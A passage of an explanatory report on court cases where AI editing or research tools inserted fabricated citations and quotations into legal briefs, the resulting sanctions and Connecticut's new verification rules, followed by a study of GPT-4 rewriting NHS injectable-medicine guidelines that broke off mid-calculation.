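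Buchalter already had rules that should have prevented the error. Its lawyers could use only AI products the firm had approved, had to tell supervising lawyers when they used one, and had to check the output independently. Larsen and colleagues conceded that Bernstein appeared to have broken all these rules. Larsen, who received the draft, had worked with Bernstein for more than two years, trusted his research and did not look up the cases.

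Bernstein also knew that AI can invent cases, and wrote that he therefore avoided using it for research. The Volokh Conspiracy interprets this to mean that he did not connect that risk with what he thought of as editing. Training that warns lawyers about AI research may not reach someone who believes he is using a grammar tool.

A lawyer who signs a brief in federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Bernstein admitted breaking that rule. Simon had told the nonprofit to propose its own penalty, and the firm's offer had several parts:

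- It would refund or write off what the client owed for the reply, and charge nothing for the work of answering the judge.
- It would pay any reasonable legal fees that the false citations had caused the defendants.
- Bernstein would take further courses on AI, and the firm would continue to train its staff and consider new safeguards.
- Bernstein and the firm would give $5,000 to a legal aid charity.

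Two days later, Simon (2025) wrote in *Order Resolving Order to Show Cause* that these steps satisfied him and that he would impose no formal sanctions. He made no finding on whether Bernstein's account was true. Simon had already denied the nonprofit's fee motion because it came too early in the case, so the false citations probably did not change the result. However, they led newspapers to name the nonprofit in stories about fake cases.

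Larsen and colleagues also cited two earlier cases in which lawyers gave similar explanations. In Massachusetts, a lawyer said she had intended ChatGPT only to check spelling and grammar and to format her jury instructions and motions, and had not realised it made other changes. The judge found her apology sincere and ordered her to take a course on drafting jury instructions. In Florida, a lawyer said Copilot had inserted false quotations while he was using it only for editing, and the court accepted his offer to take at least four courses. Buchalter had good reason to choose cases with lenient outcomes, so these two don't show how courts usually respond.

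### Twenty-one false quotations in a California appeal

Amir Mostafavi's brief contained many more errors. He represented Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent who had sued two property owners over unpaid wages and commissions. The owners asked for summary judgment, which would end the case without a trial. One judge refused because they had filed too close to the hearing date, but a different judge granted their second request. On appeal, Noland argued that the trial court should not have considered it.

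The California Court of Appeal published its opinion in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025) as a warning, though it would not normally have done so for such a straightforward appeal. In Mostafavi's opening brief, 21 of the 23 case quotations were fabricated, and his reply brief contained many more fabrications. A few of the cases he cited did not exist. Most were real but did not contain the words he quoted, and many dealt with other subjects.

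One false quotation shows why such errors are dangerous. According to the brief, the court in *Schimmel v. Levin* held that the rule against repeated requests applies even if a judge refused the earlier one on procedural grounds, as had happened to Noland. The real decision does not mention summary judgment, and California's Supreme Court had held in 2005 that the rule does not limit what a trial court may reconsider. The quotation gave Noland's argument support that the law did not, and it was specific enough that a reader would have had no reason to find it odd.

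At the hearing, Mostafavi said that he had written the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and then run the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. He filed the enhanced briefs without reading them. The court listed Claude, Gemini and Grok among the tools he had relied on. James Mixon, the court's managing attorney, wrote in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the platforms "amplified each other's fabrications". The opinion does not fully support that claim, because it establishes that the later programs failed to stop the false quotations but does not identify which program produced which quotation. The false quotations sounded right, which is all a chatbot can judge if it does not look up the decision.

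Mostafavi asked to correct the briefs instead of paying a fine. The court refused and ordered him to pay $10,000 and give Noland a copy of the opinion. It called the amount "conservative", since he had expressed remorse and said that the errors were unintentional. It also had its clerk send the opinion to the State Bar, which regulates lawyers in California. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* described the fine as a record. The judges could have dismissed the appeal because of the false authorities, but nothing indicated that Noland knew about them, so they decided it on its merits and ruled against her.

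The property owners asked the court to make Noland pay all their legal fees, but it awarded only their court costs. The court noted that their lawyer had not reported the false quotations and had apparently learned of them only when the court raised the issue. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel's AI Hallucinations?* (2025) asks whether lawyers must now catch their opponents' fake citations if they want their fees paid. The ruling may suggest this, but the court did not establish a duty to check an opponent's quotations, and it also denied the fees because the owners had never filed a sworn statement of them.

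Mostafavi told CalMatters that it is unrealistic to expect lawyers to give up AI, because it has become an important tool, much as online databases largely replaced law libraries. He advised caution until the programs stop generating false information, and predicted that meanwhile "we're going to have some victims". The court also accepted lawyers' use of AI, writing that there is nothing inherently wrong with using it appropriately. The two disagree about whether the damage is unavoidable, and the court has the better argument. A chatbot can generate text that merely resembles court decisions, whereas a legal database retrieves real ones. Mostafavi could also have found the problem by looking up 23 quotations before he filed.

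His descriptions of what he asked the AI to do are not quite consistent. He told the court in writing that he had relied on AI "to support citation of legal issues", which sounds like a request for authorities. At the hearing he spoke of enhancing a draft, and he told CalMatters that he did not know ChatGPT would add citations. All of this could be true if, for example, he asked ChatGPT to make the arguments stronger and better supported, but the opinion does not give his prompt. The court accepted that he had not known about hallucinations or meant to deceive anyone, but it did not examine how the quotations got into the brief.

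### Explanations that courts rejected

In *Fletcher*, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi tested a lawyer's explanation for errors in a court filing. Heather Hersh had filed a reply brief in an appeal against sanctions that a trial judge had imposed on another lawyer at her firm. The appeal succeeded in January 2026, but by then the judges had found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in her brief. She had attributed one of the quotations to the opponent's brief. She also wrote that an earlier decision had reversed a sanctions award, when it had upheld one, and that the other side had never served a motion, when it had.

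Hersh first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and she did not mention AI. The court did not believe this and sent her more questions. She then named several legal websites as her sources. The court checked the case summaries on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw and found none of the false quotations there. Google Scholar, which she also named, has no such summaries, and her two remaining sources were generative AI products. When the court asked directly about AI, she said she had used it only to help organise her arguments and split up long paragraphs.

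Elrod did not find this credible. She concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief and that Hersh had not checked it. She ordered Hersh to pay $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lighter if Hersh had taken responsibility and been more open.

The finding that Hersh misled the court has strong support, because she kept attributing the quotations to summaries that nobody could find. The finding that AI wrote the brief is a reasonable inference but has weaker support, since Elrod did not cite a prompt, a chat log or an earlier draft. Asking AI to reorganise a brief can also produce false quotations, so they don't prove that Hersh asked it to do more. But if reorganising had caused them, her draft from before the edit would have been the obvious evidence to show the court, and she blamed websites instead.

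Glenn Ellis, a lawyer, initially blamed writing assistants for faulty citations in a brief he wrote for a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He represented the estate of a former executive who had accused Athena Construction Group of fraudulently obtaining government contracts. In July 2025 Athena asked to postpone the trial, and Ellis wrote the brief to oppose the delay. In *Smith v. Athena Construction Group, Inc.* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta found errors in all nine of its citations. Four did not support the points Ellis cited them for, four came with fabricated quotations, and one had a fabricated quotation from a case that did not exist.

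Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case* (2025) reported that, in his first explanation, Ellis suspected the writing-correction programs Grammarly and ProWritingAid of inserting the errors and the legal research product Lexis+ AI of failing to catch them. He thought quotation marks had also appeared around some passages he had meant as paraphrases. He attributed the misread precedents to his own error. *DC Judge Demands More Details On Atty's Fake Citations* (Sawicki, 2025) reported that the judge called the explanations he had received so far "wholly inadequate".

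Ellis then gave a different account. According to the sanctions order of October 2025, also titled *Smith v. Athena Construction Group, Inc.* (2025), he said in an updated response that he had used an AI legal research tool to find the authorities and had copied them into the brief, with descriptions or excerpts, without checking them. He now thought that either he had mistakenly put quotation marks around descriptions or the tool had wrongly presented them as quotations. Mehta found his conduct reckless and ordered him to pay the fees and costs of Athena's motion and reply. Athena's lawyers had pointed out most of the errors within two days, whereas the property owners' lawyer in *Noland* had reported none of the errors in that case.

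A writing assistant could plausibly turn a paraphrase into a false quotation by adding quotation marks. In *Tercero v. Sacramento Logistics* (2025), another lawyer gave the same explanation for eight citations and described the mistakes in her brief as typographical errors. But added quotation marks cannot explain the invented cases in Ellis's brief, or why four real cases failed to support his points. After his updated response, nothing in the order suggests that Grammarly or ProWritingAid added any citation. Ellis's case is better evidence about AI research, and about the explanations lawyers give under pressure, than about rewriting.

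### How far to believe "I only edited"

Lawyers who file false citations have reasons to describe their use of AI as editing. It sounds less careless than asking a chatbot for the law, and it makes the false citations look like an unexpected software fault. Buchalter argued for leniency on this basis, pointing out that most lawyers sanctioned over AI had intentionally used it for research. Elrod's comment about lighter penalties gives lawyers a reason to confess early, but it may also tempt them to understate what they did.

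Lawyers can add to the original misconduct when they try to explain or correct it. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), which concerned briefs with AI fabrications, the lawyers continued their misconduct in their motion to correct the briefs, at the hearing and in their response to the court's questions, according to a staff summary of the decision. In a case in Tacoma, Washington, a lawyer blamed dozens of errors on her unfamiliarity with two consumer AI tools. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) reports that her corrected filing still contained some of the false citations her opponents had pointed out. The judge fined her $3,000 and required her to certify, in every later filing in the case, that she had independently verified all the citations.

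It may not be clear who used the AI. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes a family dispute over an Oregon winery in which three briefs contained 15 fake case citations and eight fabricated quotations. The lawyers did not explain themselves when the errors came to light. It later emerged that one of their clients might have helped generate the false material.

The draft before the edit, the prompt and the model's output would settle most of these questions, but courts rarely publish them. One lawyer, Sandeep Seth, did give the court his prompts and much of the output, although he had used ChatGPT for research. *Response to Show Cause Order* (Cooper, Joe and colleagues, 2026) includes a sworn declaration by Seth, who had added false authorities to a brief in a patent case. He reproduced two prompts, with the spelling corrected, and the passages that ChatGPT returned. One prompt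 asked for an argument based on federal case law for keeping his expert's report in the case. The other told ChatGPT to take the role of a judge and write an order in his favour "with caselaw support".

Seth had written a draft of the argument before he turned to ChatGPT, and he estimated that about 95% of the brief's arguments were his own. He could have said that he used AI to strengthen a finished draft, which would have sounded much like Mostafavi's account, but his prompts show that he asked for case law. Even his unusually detailed declaration contains a mistake. Seth lists five cases from ChatGPT's first answer, then writes that he used "three of these four". Lawyers who reconstruct their steps from memory months later, without their prompts, will probably make larger mistakes.

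Bernstein described his prompt but did not quote it in the passages that The Volokh Conspiracy printed. Still, his account is the most believable of the four. He gave it under oath and admitted in it that he had not carefully reviewed Copilot's revisions before filing. Simon identified only two false cases, which is more consistent with AI editing a draft that already contained real research than with AI writing the whole brief. The Volokh Conspiracy could not vouch for the account but considered it quite plausible. A Connecticut order about citations that ChatGPT changed after a lawyer had checked them also makes it more plausible. Mostafavi's account is less certain, because he described his use of AI in different ways and 21 false quotations are a lot for an edit to add.

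Each of these lawyers could have caught the errors by looking up every citation in the final version, whichever program had produced it. Which of them told the truth therefore matters only a little to a reader deciding whether to let a chatbot polish a brief. It matters much more to anyone estimating how often asking a chatbot to improve writing adds false citations.

### What the Charlotin database can count

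Readers cannot answer that question from the largest public collection of such cases, a database run by Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It listed 1,455 cases worldwide on 17 May 2026. A web post, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), gave the total as 1,545 on 4 June, which would mean about five new cases a day. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had found 116 on 25 May 2025, so the total grew more than twelvefold in a year. Some of that growth may reflect better reporting, since the database became widely known and Charlotin invites readers to send him cases.

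These totals include people who represented themselves. Elrod counted 239 cases of hallucinations by lawyers in the United States in the database on 18 February 2026, excluding self-represented litigants and judges.

The database does not separate editing from drafting or research. It has columns for the court, the date, the kind of party, the AI tool, the type of false material and the penalty, but none for what the person asked the tool to do. Some entries, including the one for *Mata*, describe this in their notes. Someone could read all the notes and sort the cases by hand, but for many the only evidence would be the lawyer's own explanation.

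With some exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. His count therefore excludes cases in which a rewrite added a false quotation but neither the judge nor the other side looked it up.

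## Checked citations that ChatGPT changed before filing in Connecticut

In January 2026, GLG Law, a firm in Wallingford, Connecticut, filed briefs in two appeals before the state's Supreme Court, *Kosel Equity v. MacGregor* and *TOV Realty v. Suarez*, and both contained errors. The lawyers said they had researched the law in a legal database and that ChatGPT had then changed their text without their noticing. The court attributed seven errors to ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Conn. Justices Order Education For Atty Who Missed AI Flubs*. ChatGPT appears to have altered material that the lawyers had already checked, whereas Copilot added two citations to a draft in the Oregon trademark case.

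### Two appeals about evictions

Both landlords were trying to evict tenants who had complained to a fair rent commission, a local body that can limit excessive rents. In the Connecticut Supreme Court's *TOV Realty, LLC v. Suarez* (2026), Angel Suarez paid $700 a month for a Hartford apartment, a discount from the $1,050 in his lease. When the landlord ended the discount, Suarez complained, and the commission found the increase unfair. The landlord sued to evict him for unpaid rent and challenged the commission's decision in court. A trial judge paused the eviction case until that challenge was over, and the landlord appealed the pause. In *Kosel*, a trial judge let Middletown's commission join the eviction case against Mark MacGregor, and the landlord objected.

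There was little earlier law on either question. At the March hearing, Kosel's lawyers argued that no reported Connecticut decision had addressed whether a commission could join an eviction case, according to Law360. The justices had never ruled on the question in *TOV*, which was how the fair rent laws and the eviction laws fit together. A false quotation can do more damage when judges have few real decisions to compare it with.

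### What counsel asked ChatGPT to do

The court put five questions to GLG Law about the errors. Ian Gottlieb, who argued both appeals, signed the answers in Kosel Equity's *Memorandum* (2026), dated 19 February. He wrote that counsel had researched the law in Lexis, a commercial database, and drafted the brief before using ChatGPT. Counsel then used it to organise and format the draft, look for duplicate arguments, and for "refinement", in particular to bring the brief within the court's word limit. According to Gottlieb, ChatGPT never replaced legal research.

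In *Connecticut Supreme Court Reckons With AI Hallucinations*, Cousins lists Lexis among the generative AI platforms that the lawyers admitted using. The memorandum mentions Lexis only as counsel's research tool, and Lexis offers both ordinary searches of court decisions and AI products. If counsel used an AI product, some errors could have been in the draft before ChatGPT edited it. The court's finding makes this unlikely for the seven errors it attributed to ChatGPT.

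Gottlieb did not quote his prompts, but the tasks he listed carry different risks. Formatting a brief need not change any words, and a model can list duplicate arguments without editing the draft. Meeting a word limit, however, requires cuts. Unless the prompt specifies which words must stay, the model may shorten quotations like any other sentence. The memorandum described the changes as intuitive ("Counsel did not notice that AI had intuitively made changes to the brief"), but a request to shorten a text is a request for changes.

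In *TOV*, the justices quoted a 2009 decision's description of summary process, Connecticut's name for an eviction case: "Summary process is a special statutory procedure designed to provide an expeditious remedy." To take an invented example, a model shortening this passage might return "Summary process is designed to give landlords a quick remedy", with the quotation marks and the citation still in place. The case is real, the page number is correct and the statement of law is fair, but the court did not write that sentence.

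In one example given by the legal-aid groups that exposed the errors, GLG Law quoted a phrase that was not in the decision it cited and that, the groups wrote, no other court had ever written either, according to Government Technology's *Connecticut Supreme Court Asked to Dismiss Case Due to AI*. ChatGPT may have reworded a real quotation, which would fit Gottlieb's account, or made the phrase up entirely. Comparing the filed brief with the draft that counsel gave ChatGPT would show which.

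### How the errors came to light

On 5 December, the Connecticut Supreme Court invited anyone interested to file an amicus curiae ("friend of the court") brief on the legal questions in the *Kosel* appeal by 9 February (*The Supreme Court Is Soliciting Amicus Curiae Briefs*, 2025). GLG Law filed Kosel's brief about a month later, on 9 January. Four organisations, including the New Haven Legal Assistance Association and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, answered the invitation with help from a Yale Law School clinic.

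Gottlieb wrote that counsel learned of the errors when they read the groups' brief on the evening of 10 February. They reported themselves to the court's chief clerk the next day and filed an errata sheet, a list of corrections, on 13 February. To prepare it, they compared the quotations and formatting in their own brief with the original sources by hand. The same comparison before 9 January would probably have prevented the episode.

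The errors went uncorrected for about a month. The tenant in *Kosel* and the Middletown commission both had lawyers, but Gottlieb credited the outside groups with finding the errors. The justices received the corrections more than two weeks before hearing both appeals on 2 March, so the false quotations had little chance of affecting the decisions.

### Why the errors survived the check

Gottlieb wrote that counsel had failed to proof the citations properly, but also that they had reviewed every citation against Lexis and the source documents. These two answers seem to conflict, but both can be true if the review came before ChatGPT's last edit. The memorandum does not give the order of the steps, but this order is the most likely, because anyone who compared the final brief with the cited decisions should have noticed a quotation that did not appear in them.

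If a lawyer verifies 100 citations on Monday and a model rewrites the brief on Tuesday, the citations in the new version are unverified. This problem is easy to overlook because people usually leave formatting and word count until after the legal work. A careful lawyer who follows that order might therefore still file false quotations. The remedy is a post-edit check, which compares the final text with its sources after the last AI change. Any further AI edit, however small, requires another check.

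Rereading the final brief would not have been enough to catch the changes. If a reworded quotation still makes the right legal point, a lawyer who knows the subject has no reason to question it. Having checked the original may even make the lawyer less suspicious, because the case name and the legal point are both familiar. An invented case or a reversed argument would be easier to notice.

Spot checks are also unreliable when errors are rare. Suppose a colleague had looked up one citation in ten, chosen at random. Each of the seven errors would have had a 90% chance of escaping, so the chance of missing all of them would have been

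$$0.9^7 \approx 0.48$$

or about 48%. And if the colleague did find one error, the other six would probably still be in the briefs, unless the discovery prompted a full check.

After the errors came to light, GLG Law added a check of quotations and citations before filing and a review by more than one lawyer. The check addresses the problem directly, provided that nobody uses ChatGPT on the brief afterwards. The review helps only if the additional lawyer opens the sources. In the Oregon case, the author sent his draft to two colleagues, and it still reached the judge with two false cases.

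### The call to dismiss the appeal

The legal-aid groups asked the court to dismiss Kosel's appeal and impose sanctions that would deter others. They argued that false citations are hard to find in a long brief and suggest precedents that do not exist. They also argued that false citations do the most harm to people who are poor or have no lawyer. These people may lack the time and money to look up every case, and may assume that the other side's lawyer has described the law honestly.

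This argument is particularly strong in eviction cases. MacGregor's lawyer, Jane Kelleher, told the justices that most Connecticut tenants still have no lawyer in legal proceedings. A tenant who receives a brief with a false quotation may conclude that the law is against them and move out, and no judge would examine the brief. But this harm was only feared in these two appeals, where both tenants had lawyers.

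The errors did some harm. The court limited amicus briefs to 4,000 words, so the false citations took up space the groups could have used to discuss rent law. The court and its clerk also had to deal with the corrections, the memorandum and the question of sanctions.

The California court in *Noland* declined to dismiss the appeal because dismissal would have severely penalized a client who had not written the brief. In Connecticut, dismissal could also have hurt other tenants. In June, the justices decided *TOV* on its merits and unanimously upheld the pause in the eviction. Their opinion does not mention ChatGPT or the errors. Suarez's lawyer, Doug Butler, called the ruling "a great benefit to the tenants of Connecticut" in Connecticut Public's *CT Supreme Court sides with tenants in key Fair Rent Commission case* (2026). If the court had dismissed the appeal over its citations, Suarez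 would have kept his pause, but other tenants would have had no precedent to rely on.

### Education as the sanction

The court dealt with the lawyers' conduct separately. In June, it ordered the firm and one of its attorneys to explain why it should not sanction them, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Connecticut Family Law in 2026* (Shattuck, Nelson and Nemiroff, 2026). On 31 July, after a hearing that month, the justices ordered a GLG Law attorney to complete continuing legal education. They attributed the errors to negligence, meaning carelessness rather than intent to deceive.

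The memorandum contains several facts in counsel's favour. Counsel contacted the clerk within a day of learning about the errors, corrected the brief two days later, told their client and admitted using ChatGPT when the court asked. They also accepted full responsibility and changed their procedures. The self-report deserves only some credit, since the legal-aid groups had already described the errors in a brief to the same court. Still, counsel could have disputed the criticism or blamed a website, as the lawyer in *Fletcher* did.

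The penalty was mild compared with the $10,000 fine in *Noland*, but there were also fewer mistakes. A federal judge in Connecticut had treated another lawyer, David Stich, similarly in February. After Stich filed a brief with AI-generated quotes, the judge ordered him to take three hours of courses on responsible AI use and share what he learned with other lawyers. A few months earlier, Stich had been ordered to pay $500 for filing fake citations.

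### Connecticut's rules on AI editing

When GLG Law filed its briefs, Connecticut's state courts had no specific rule on generative AI. The rules committee of the Superior Court, the state's trial court, discussed one on 9 February, the day before counsel learned of their errors, but took no action. *Conn. Court Rule Would Make Lawyers Verify All AI Citations* (Sawicki, 2026) reported that by April the committee had proposed a rule covering both lawyers and people who represent themselves. The judges adopted it in June, with immediate effect, as Section 4-9 of the Practice Book, the state's collection of court rules.

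The rule applies to anyone who uses generative AI in the "creation or editing" of a document for the court, as quoted in Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. They must independently verify "all citations, legal authorities or evidence produced by generative AI". The definition of generative AI lists ChatGPT, Grok, Harvey and several other products and ends with "similar technology", which should include Copilot.

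The possible sanctions include a nonsuit, which ends a plaintiff's case, and a default judgment, which makes a defendant lose without a trial. Anyone who files a document also represents that they have reviewed the rule and made diligent efforts to comply with it. Under a companion change to Section 4-2(b), signing a court paper certifies compliance. The person who files is entirely responsible for compliance, and neither the judge nor the clerk has to look for violations.

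The federal trial court in Connecticut had already warned lawyers about AI-generated language in September 2025, in its *Notice to Counsel and Litigants Regarding AI-Assisted Research* (2025). The notice covers any such language, but a lawyer who uses ChatGPT only to shorten a brief might see "Research" in the title and think the notice doesn't apply to them. The word "editing" in Section 4-9 makes this misunderstanding less likely.

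However, the phrase "produced by generative AI" is hard to apply to cases like *Kosel*. Counsel found their authorities in Lexis, so they could have believed that ChatGPT had produced nothing they needed to verify. A court would probably treat a reworded quotation as produced by AI, but a lawyer can't know that the wording has changed without checking it. The only safe way to comply is to verify every citation and quotation in the final document, including those that a person found. The passages of the rule that Law360 and Shattuck and colleagues quote don't specify when to verify, but a check before the last edit would miss any changes made in that edit.

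Hilary Miller, a Connecticut lawyer facing possible sanctions over AI errors in a trademark case about taco restaurants, gave a more useful description of the duty. He told a federal judge that verification requires every quotation to be exact, every page reference correct and every paraphrase faithful to its source. Checking against this standard would have caught GLG Law's errors, and the standard applies whether a person or an AI wrote the words.

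Section 4-9 also puts at risk some of the people the legal-aid groups wanted to protect. A tenant without a lawyer might ask ChatGPT to tidy up an answer in an eviction case, and it might change a citation. The tenant is less likely than a law firm to have Lexis to check the citation, and could face a default judgment and lose the apartment. The rule allows such penalties but doesn't require them, so the outcome depends largely on how judges treat people who made an honest mistake.

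In July, the state's Appellate and Supreme Courts published their own AI rules, also effective immediately. The rules created more ways to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *New Conn. High Court Rules Put Filers On Hook For AI Errors*, while the justices were still considering what to do in the GLG Law matter.

### The paralegal who swapped the citations

Similar errors can arise without AI. In *Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Food Group*, a federal case in New Jersey that drew attention in April 2026, a brief attributed quotations to the wrong decisions and relied on cases that had not been good law for decades. Judge Evelyn Padin and the opposing lawyers noticed the problems. After months of investigation and a hearing, Padin concluded that nobody had used generative AI, according to Above the Law's *It's Not An AI Hallucination*.

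A paralegal had drafted much of the brief. A lawyer who has since left the firm told her that it needed citations from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind trial courts in New Jersey. She seems to have kept the draft's existing quotations from other courts but replaced their citations with Third Circuit ones, so the brief credited the Third Circuit with words it had not written. Geoffrey Mott, who signed the brief, had reviewed only the first draft.

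Mott and the paralegal at first blamed the former colleague for inserting the bad citations. Padin ordered Mott to pay a sum based on the other side's legal fees and to take two courses on ethics and AI. She said he might have avoided the payment by investigating promptly and giving an accurate account at the start. She reasoned that the lawyer who files a brief must ensure that it is accurate, whether a person or a language model made the errors.

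If counsel's account is correct, the quotations in the Connecticut filing were accurate until ChatGPT edited them, and would have stayed accurate if counsel had made the cuts themselves. On that account, ChatGPT caused the errors, and they reached the court because nobody checked the quotations after the edit. Above the Law concludes that the real error in such cases is human. This is right about responsibility, but it does not rule out AI as a cause. The New Jersey case shows that checking too early is dangerous whoever makes the later changes.

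AI also makes this kind of mistake easier to make. The paralegal had to misunderstand an instruction and then attach each quotation to a case it did not come from. Most people who edit legal documents know that they must not alter the words inside quotation marks, and someone who does so knows which passages they changed. ChatGPT can rewrite a whole brief in minutes, and a user who receives only the finished version has no list of the changes unless they use a tool that shows them.

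*Gutierrez* also shows that a false quotation alone is poor evidence that a chatbot wrote it, and even poorer evidence of whether someone asked the chatbot to research, draft or edit. Chief Judge Elrod observed in *Fletcher* that AI errors are now often false quotations credited to real cases. The New Jersey brief had the same kind of error, yet a judge who had sworn statements and held a hearing still needed months to rule out AI.

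## Medicine guidelines revised by AI for easier reading

*Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines* (Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could make guidelines from the Injectable Medicines Guide, an online guide from the UK's National Health Service, easier to read while keeping their content. GPT-4 made the text slightly easier to read, but it also dropped or changed content that pharmacists considered clinically relevant. Nurses preparing injections act on the guideline itself, often within minutes, so they may have less chance to catch such changes than a judge or opposing lawyer, who can look up a changed quotation before anyone relies on it.

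### How nurses use the guide

The guide covers more than 350 intravenous medicines, which go directly into a vein. Staff opened it about 3 million times a year (Jones, McGrogan and colleagues, 2020, *User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration*). Most are nurses on hospital wards. A nurse may have to dissolve a powder, draw up the right volume, add it to a bag of fluid and set the rate of the infusion. Nurses typically consult the guide at each step.

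Nurses have little time to read medicine guidelines. In interviews for *User Testing to Improve Retrieval and Comprehension of Information in Guidelines* (Jones, Franklin and colleagues, 2020), one nurse complained that the guide's writers "are presuming you have half an hour to read all this". Another, with 31 years of experience, said that finding all the information could take 20 minutes, and that this was how errors happened.

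Even accurate wording can cause mistakes. The entry for voriconazole, an antifungal drug, read "give over 1–3 hours (maximum rate 3 mg/kg/hour)". In a simulation by Jones, McGrogan and colleagues, the prescribed dose was 6 mg/kg, so the infusion had to last at least two hours. Some nurses used the first number they saw and gave the dose over one hour. There is a good case for rewriting text like this, but changing even a few words can affect how nurses give a drug.

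### How the study worked

The researchers and the guide's editors chose 20 guidelines for adults, including some for high-risk or complicated medicines. There were three versions of each:

- the original, which hospitals were using in 2019
- GPT-4's revision of the original
- the 2024 version, which the guide's authors had revised by hand, following new advice on format and clear writing.

The researchers adapted the 2020 advice for human authors into prompts asking GPT-4 to improve clarity and readability without altering the content. The advice drew on an earlier project in which nurses tried out two of the guidelines. This instruction is narrower than "improve this", but GPT-4 still had to distinguish content from clutter. Early prompts that followed the advice too closely led to overgeneralisation, omissions and additions, so the researchers left some of it out.

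The prompts also required a similarity score above 0.9 between the old and new text. The researchers knew that GPT-4 couldn't calculate such a score, but hoped that mentioning one would keep its edits close to the original.

Three intensive care pharmacists, whom the team knew professionally, independently compared GPT-4's versions with the originals. They looked for clinically relevant omissions, additions and changes of meaning in nine kinds of subsection, such as dilution and adverse effects. They also rated on a five-point scale which version was easier to understand. They did not assess the manual revisions, so the study can't show whether human authors made fewer such errors.

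### Easier to read, with content missing

The researchers calculated two readability scores, SMOG (Simple Measure of Gobbledygook) and the Flesch-Kincaid grade. Both estimate how many years of education a reader needs, so a lower score means the text is easier to read.

| Version | Average SMOG grade | Average Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
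| Manual revision | 11.8 | 11.9 |

GPT-4 improved the originals' SMOG grade by an average of 0.32, and the human authors improved it by 0.46. Both gains were statistically significant, but the difference between them was not. The Flesch-Kincaid grades did not differ significantly at all.

The pharmacists favoured GPT-4's version more clearly. In their 60 overall ratings, they preferred it 26 times, the original 11 times and neither 23 times. All but two of the preferences were slight. The pharmacists liked the concise wording and bullet points, but noted that GPT-4 had sometimes achieved this by leaving information out.

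The table shows how many of the 153 subsections had each kind of error, and how many pharmacists reported it.

| Error | One pharmacist | Two pharmacists | All three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 14 | 8 | 8 | 30 (20%) |
| Addition | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 (5%) |
| Change of meaning | 16 | 2 | 0 | 18 (12%) |

Between 20% and 36% of the subsections had at least one error. This is a range because a subsection could have more than one kind of error. Only two of the 20 guidelines, those for paracetamol and the epilepsy drug levetiracetam, had no errors.

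The pharmacists often disagreed about where the errors were. The researchers report high agreement, with a Gwet's AC of 0.92 for changes of meaning, but Fleiss' kappa is much lower, as it was for Wu and colleagues' annotators. Calculated from the published counts, it is about 0.54 for omissions and only 0.06 for changes of meaning.

The pharmacists may have disagreed partly about what counts as clinically relevant, but that can't explain all of their disagreement. In one guideline, GPT-4 changed "hypotension" (low blood pressure) to "hypertension" (high blood pressure). The three pharmacists never all reported a change of meaning in the same subsection, so at least one of them did not report this error. A hospital that asks a single expert to approve a rewrite should expect to miss some serious errors.

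### What a nurse might do differently

A nurse who saw "hypertension" listed as a side effect would watch for a rise in blood pressure. If the patient's blood pressure fell instead, the nurse would probably notice, but might not suspect the drug and might be slow to stop the infusion.

GPT-4 also changed "mg/mL" to "mg", which turns a concentration into an amount. Suppose a 10 mL vial contains 10 mg/mL, or 100 mg in total. A nurse who read "10 mg" as the vial's total contents would use five vials for a 50 mg dose and give 500 mg. The vial's label should prevent this, but nurses already find concentrations difficult. In the first round of interviews by Jones, Franklin and colleagues, seven of ten nurses did not allow for the volume that dissolved powder adds, so they would have measured the dose wrongly.

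Some of GPT-4's versions omitted the contents of whole subsections, such as those on extravasation (when a drug leaks out of the vein into the surrounding tissue) and compatibility (which medicines can safely run through the same line). A nurse without the extravasation advice might treat a swollen arm as a minor problem, and one without the compatibility advice might combine two medicines that should not mix, or delay one while phoning the pharmacy. Other versions omitted a single detail, such as information about one of several doses, and a nurse giving that dose might follow the instructions for a different one.

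The researchers caused one type of omission themselves when they misunderstood a recommendation from the earlier project and instructed GPT-4 to "remove information about the size of the bags". Six of the pharmacists' 12 comments about omissions from the dilution subsections concerned the missing bag volume. If a nurse chooses too small a bag, the infusion is too concentrated. In the earlier interviews, only three of ten nurses could work out the right bag from a range of concentrations, but all ten could after the researchers replaced the range with suggested volumes. Listing the permitted changes in the prompt does not prevent this kind of omission if one of the listed changes is a mistake. The bad instruction explains only a small part of the omissions, though, since most were in other subsections.

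GPT-4 also strengthened claims. For example, it made a possible side effect sound probable, which might lead a nurse to blame the drug for a symptom with another cause. It also weakened a safety warning, which might lead a nurse to skip a precaution. The paper includes no example of an addition. GPT-4 did not change the names of any medicines or their order.

No nurse used GPT-4's versions in the study, so these harms are only feared.

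### Why readability scores miss changed content

The standard formulas for the two scores are

$$\text{SMOG} = 1.0430\sqrt{30 \times \frac{P}{S}} + 3.1291$$

$$\text{Flesch-Kincaid} = 0.39\,\frac{W}{S} + 11.8\,\frac{Y}{W} - 15.59$$

where S is the number of sentences, W the number of words, Y the number of syllables and P the number of words with three or more syllables. The source text does not appear in either formula. "Hypotension" and "hypertension" both have four syllables, so swapping one for the other changes neither score.

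Deleting content can even improve a score. An invented guideline with 30 sentences and 77 long words has a SMOG grade of about 12.28, close to the average for the originals. Suppose a model deletes the sentence "Monitor for hypotension, bradycardia and respiratory depression" (bradycardia is a slow heartbeat). This sentence has five long words, so 72 remain in 29 sentences:

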